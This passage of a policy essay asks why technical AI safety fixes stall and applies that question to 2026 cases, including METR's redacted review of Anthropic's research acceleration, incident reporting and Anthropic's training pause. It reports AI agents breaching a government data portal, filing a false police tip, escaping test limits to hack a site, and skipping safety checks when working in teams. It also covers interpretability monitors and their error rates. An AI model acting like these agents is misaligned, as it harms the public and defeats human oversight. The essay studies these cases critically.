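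The choice of cases makes this worse. All four main cases stalled, so they show at most how often the signs accompany failure. A forecaster also needs to know how often they accompany success. Suppose that 70 of 100 proposed tools will stall for institutional reasons, and that the signs are present in 90 percent of those that stall and 60 percent of those that succeed. The list would flag 63 failures and 18 successes, so the chance that a flagged tool would stall is

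63 / (63 + 18) ≈ 78 percent.

A researcher who ignored the signs and expected every tool to stall would be right 70 percent of the time. The list of signs would have added very little, even though nine out of ten tools that stalled showed them. If only 20 percent of the successful tools had shown the signs, 91 percent of the tools with the signs would have stalled, and the list would have been worth using.

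Nobody has measured these rates, and there is no validated instrument for measuring them. The formal version of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules comes closest, but Almudi and colleagues illustrated it with only two cases: dyes, where they already knew the outcome, and large-scale energy storage, where there was no outcome yet. A proper test would take a few dozen proposals from a single year, have people who did not know the outcomes rate each one for the signs, and compare the ratings with use five or ten years later. Old conference proceedings would supply the proposals, but raters who had never heard of the successful ones would be hard to find.

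Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", a term they apply to some documentation and auditing of models. A checklist of six signs could easily become another such ritual. For now, it is better to use the checklist to start a debate about a proposal than to give the proposal a score.

### Should researchers build the tool anyway?

Many researchers would say they should build the tool even if early signs suggest it won't be enough. They can't change a company's incentives or pass a law, but they can build tools, and even partial use may do some good. This argument is strong, and the record supports much of it.

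A tool can relieve harm while people work on a fuller solution. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* describes this as part of Weinberg's original case for quick fixes. One example is methadone, which is discussed in *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021). Critics object that people who take it in place of heroin are still addicted to a narcotic. But its effect can last more than a day, so patients no longer have to find another dose every few hours and can live much more normally. It would have been cruel to withhold it until the causes of addiction were removed.

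A working tool also lets legislators impose a legal duty, as with the EU's rule on marking text (section 4). A company with even a working prototype of a watermark cannot easily tell legislators that nobody knows how to make one.

Another advantage of a successful fix, according to Sarewitz and Nelson (quoted by Pielke), is that it lets people keep "the diversity of values and interests" that would otherwise prevent them from acting together. Parents who disagree about almost everything else can all want their children protected from measles. This advantage disappears when the dispute is about the values themselves, as it was with COMPAS.

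The case against building a technical tool is that it can reduce the pressure to solve a problem without solving it. Hight and Norbisrath describe a copper smelter in Montana whose arsenic was killing cattle soon after it opened in 1902. In 1923 the company installed a device that cut its arsenic emissions to about a third. It sold some of the captured arsenic for insecticides, and the rest piled up. When the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of concentrated arsenic dust remained on the site, and in 1987 the government moved everyone out of a nearby community.

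Hight and Norbisrath suggest that the device may have made the harm worse overall. They give no figures to settle this, and cutting emissions by two thirds was surely good for people living downwind at the time. The device delayed a better remedy only if the company or the government would otherwise have done more, which is far from obvious after two decades of complaints.

Critics of technical approaches to AI make a similar claim. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) warns that treating ethical problems as design flaws keeps them out of democratic decision-making. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) adds that work on fair algorithms often does not change the social conditions that cause much of the harm. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a tool delayed a law. Text watermarks did the opposite by helping to make the law workable.

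The danger of delay is greatest when a company can present a tool's output as proof that it has dealt with the problem. The practitioners mentioned in Section 6 ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and picked the ones that justified their model. Kroll and colleagues give an example from aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A tool that produces a badge, score or certificate therefore needs more caution than one that only performs a task, such as encrypting a web page.

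Researchers might also have done more good by putting some of the effort that went into ever more elaborate debiasing methods into finding out why companies were not using the methods they already had.

Researchers should usually build the first version of a tool, because it may help some people immediately and without it nobody can know what to require. The case for building another version weakens each time, especially if use did not rise after the previous one. By then, studying the tool's intended users is probably worth more than improving its accuracy by another few points.

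### What to put in a proposal

A researcher can name precisely who would have to adopt the solution. "Industry" is too vague because it includes companies with opposite interests. The 2020 white paper on provenance listed social media platforms among the publishers who "wish to have better information" about which content to trust. Twitter was one of the project's leaders, but none of the paper's 11 listed authors worked for a social network, unless one counts Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. Asking what a platform would lose by displaying the provenance records might have revealed the weakest part of the chain years earlier.

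Discussions of technical solutions usually stay vague about whose support they depend on. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review for governments, accepts that effective approaches need "the resources and political will to implement technical solutions", but leaves political and legal measures outside its scope. That is understandable in a broad survey, but a researcher proposing a single tool can say whose resources and political will it depends on.

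A small change is often enough to let outsiders check a developer's results. Section 5's fictional company, Calder, could delete a bad result from its model card because nobody outside the company knew which tests it had run. If the template required developers to publish a list of planned tests before running them, a missing result would be obvious. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. Calder could still run secret tests first and register only the ones it expected to pass, but hiding a bad result would take more effort and more people would know about it.

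For a watermark, the equivalent would be a detector that an independent laboratory can run without asking the company each time. That access makes the key harder to protect, so the designer must weigh a greater risk of evasion against the value of an independent check. It is better to make that choice openly in the design than to leave it to a company that would prefer not to be checked.

When people disagree about how to measure success, a researcher can present the choice to those affected before building anything. For a bail program, the researcher could show judges, defendants' lawyers and victims' groups how many people each measure would wrongly detain or release in a typical year. If they still disagree, the researcher has learned that a court or legislature should take the next step.

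Finally, a proposal can include a rough estimate of how much work enforcement would take. In section 7's example, hiding a bad hiring audit stopped being worthwhile once the chance of the maximum fine exceeded about 5.5 percent. If 5,000 employers in a city used hiring software, inspectors would have to check at least 275 of them a year, chosen at random. At two working days per inspection, that would take 550 days, or between two and three full-time inspectors.

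The estimate is optimistic because it assumes inspectors discover every hidden audit they look for and the city always imposes the maximum fine. If inspectors discovered only half, the city would need about five of them. It would also need the legal power to demand an employer's records. If a proposal had included this calculation, legislators would have known about that need before they wrote the law.

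## Which current AI safety problems show the same signs?

Outside evaluation, incident reporting and the pacing of AI development all showed several of the signs in late 2026. In each case a company can lose by acting on the problem, and outsiders can hardly check whether it has. Teams of AI agents are a mixed case. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, still mainly needs better techniques.

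### An evaluation with most of the key evidence removed

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests leading AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the study.

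METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
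| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

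On the published figures alone, the true speed-up could be anywhere from slight to enormous. METR also based its judgement on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help its rivals go faster.

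Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, repeating the company's reason and adding that the information was commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

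Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than most of those in section 5. If the details would help every developer go faster, publishing them could make the danger worse, so a reader who cares only about safety might want them withheld. But the details are also worth a lot of money. Byrne wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. That goes further than the letter supports, because there are both commercial and safety reasons for this redaction, and outsiders can't tell which decided it.

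The argument is much weaker against confidential disclosure. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, so it evidently accepts that some outsiders can keep a secret. A parliamentary committee may be more likely to leak than a small research group, and agreeing once could bring similar requests from other legislatures. Those risks are reasons to choose the recipient carefully, for example a government body with secure facilities, but they don't justify leaving METR as the only outside check.

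### What the August risk report left out

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that calling this about two would have been more informative than calling it below two.

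The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

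METR's figures do not show that Anthropic's public statement was false. If progress had doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is rough, since the August claim concerned earlier models and a different baseline. Anthropic was at fault because it published a reassuring conclusion on a close question and included its doubts only in the private version.

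On November 10, five days after METR published its outside review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that the review helped prompt the announcement, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks.

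### Why METR could say as much as it did

Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured itself against it and decided how much of the measurement to publish. The company gains some credibility from an outside evaluation, but it risks helping its competitors and embarrassing itself. It could also narrow the evaluation while it is under way. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

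METR is like an auditor whose client can replace it, except that METR depends on access instead of fees. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Even so, METR has repeatedly published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and framing of a survey it relied on. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The terms vary between projects. When METR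 (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

Redactions do not always matter. Except where METR noted it, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions of the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Redactions probably matter more when the evidence is about how fast a company is improving its models and what might stop it, because that is what competitors would most like to know.

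Part of the problem is technical, because nobody has a settled way to measure acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may not speed up as much, since a quick experiment may still have to wait for a slow training run. But Anthropic would have at least as much reason to redact if it had a perfect and free measure, the standard from section 1, because an exact account of what had sped up its research would be more useful to a competitor than a vague one.

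Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but recommended that Congress subpoena the full version. Both positions are reasonable, because a voluntary evaluator has to bargain with a company that can refuse it next time, while a legislature with the power to demand documents doesn't need the company's agreement.

### Incidents that took months to report

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

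In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case among others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a burden for a company that tests models constantly.

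Each delay consists of the time the company took to notice and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring shortens the first, so that part of the problem is technical. A perfect monitor would have alerted Anthropic to the false tip within seconds, but Anthropic would still have had to phone the police.

Companies have little incentive to report incidents involving their AI agents. A company takes the blame for any incident it reports, while much of the benefit goes to the people affected and to other developers who could learn from it. A company that monitors its agents carefully and reports honestly can also look less safe than a careless competitor. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, detects 16 and reports them all, while another has 40, detects eight and reports those. The second company looks twice as safe because it reported half as many incidents, although it had twice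 as many.

Neither incident did much direct harm. Minor incidents are the easiest to keep quiet, but they are also useful evidence. A false tip in a spam folder matters little to a murder investigation, but it shows that an agent in a test can send false information to a real police department.

The reporting deadlines in section 5 would only partly solve this. A 72-hour limit that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't prevent a two-month delay in noticing it, and gives companies a slight incentive not to look. The recipient matters too. California's law sends reports of critical incidents to a state emergency office, which does little to help a health agency in Australia unless that office passes them on.

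British legislators were still asking basic questions about AI incident reporting in the autumn. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In a September letter (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Later that month, UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included, among possible questions for the companies, whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour and models getting around safeguards.

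By mid-October, OpenAI had voluntarily published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public generally learned of them months later. Without an independent count, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 19 is nearly all of the cases or a small fraction.

### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

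On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues.

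The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

That is only about 6 percent of the 42 days. Two things could offset the rest of the delay. Anthropic's researchers keep working during it, so the January run can use six more weeks of ideas and may make up much of the lost time. And if a competitor would have reached the dangerous capability first, or soon after, a delay at Anthropic hardly changes when someone first reaches it.

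Suppose the continuing research recovers three quarters of the lost time, and competitors cancel three quarters of what remains. The delay then comes to

42 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 2.6 days.

These fractions are illustrative, and they give an average, whereas the forecasters gave a median. But they show that the assumption that matters most for policy is how much of Anthropic's delay its competitors offset. If every leading competitor also delayed its next run by six weeks and recovered the same share of the lost time, competitors would offset none of Anthropic's delay. The postponement would quadruple to 10.5 days without Anthropic doing anything more.

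An estimate of two to three days is therefore best read as the effect of one company slowing down while others carry on. It would be too low if Amodei's announcement persuaded competitors or legislators to follow, and too high if competitors sped up to take advantage. It also depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have started the run, and outsiders have to rely on the company for that date.

The estimate covers only the training delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That wait probably has little direct effect. If a new model makes research 10 percent faster than its predecessor, a 14-day wait sets the work back by about 1.3 days.

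Counting days also leaves out how Anthropic uses them. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model even if it didn't delay dangerous capabilities anywhere by a single day. Outsiders can't easily confirm whether the company uses the time this way, but the check of computing power that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have been a useful starting point.

Pacing is a collective-action problem like the one section 2 described for watermarks, with larger stakes. The company that waits is put at a disadvantage, and its competitors share the benefit. Amodei seems to agree that voluntary steps are not enough. White notes in the letter that Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and that his latest essay proposes principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

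Technical work could still help here, mainly by letting companies verify that their competitors have not started a training run, since any company can already postpone its own. If this verification were reliable, each company would have less reason to fear that the others were cheating, and an agreement to pause would be easier to keep.

### Why teams of AI agents check less

Companies increasingly give a task to several AI agents at once, and the team can behave less safely than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) studied why, using software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

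More agents should mean more chances to catch an error, but this holds only if each one keeps checking. Suppose a single agent checks for a certain fault 90 percent of the time. In a team of five, each agent assumes that somebody else will look, and checks only 30 percent of the time. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent.

The team is already worse than the single agent, before counting the cases in which an agent finds the fault and passes over it.

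Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. A plausible explanation is that agents in a group chat can mention a problem without any of them being responsible for it, while a safety lead can't leave it to another agent.

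This looks like the sign from New York's bias audits, where nobody had a duty to act on the result, but it is much easier to fix. The company running the agents can assign the duty in their instructions, and the agents have no customers to lose by accepting it. The company has a reason to do so, at least when an unsafe result would damage its own software or its client's business. It has less reason to name a safety lead, or to give the lead authority to stop the work, when the harm would fall on strangers.

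The problem is therefore mostly technical by the perfect-tool standard, even though its best remedies so far come from organisational design. Assigning responsibility may work less well among companies than among AI agents, because an agent told to be the safety lead generally tries to do the job, while a company may first consider the cost.

### Interpretability still lacks the tool

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026, as Jack Lindsey described that month in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to explain neural networks completely, which proved difficult, and it now favours safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to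 be a primary line of defence.

That standard is demanding. Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions, in ten of which a model is planning something dangerous. It detects 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others, so it finds nine of the ten and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Those nine detections would be useful if somebody could sort through the alarms and another safeguard could catch the tenth session. Researchers also have no answer key for a model's internal activity, so it is hard to confirm that a plausible translation of it is correct.

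Few of the signs apply to interpretability. A developer benefits from knowing whether its own model is about to do something harmful, and it can use interpretability tools without waiting for a platform or a competitor. Anthropic put such tools into production while its own researchers still considered them unreliable, so lack of interest is probably not the main obstacle. The clearest contrast is with text watermarks, since OpenAI left a working one unused for years.

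A perfect, free interpretability tool would remove much of the present difficulty, but somebody would still have to act on what it found. If it revealed a serious fault in a model that had cost billions of dollars to train, the developer would have to choose between delaying the release and explaining the result away. If the fault were visible only inside the company, it would be as easy to leave out of a system card as Calder's 40 percent. While the tools are still too weak for such a commitment to constrain them much, developers could settle which findings would stop a release and who outside the company would see them.
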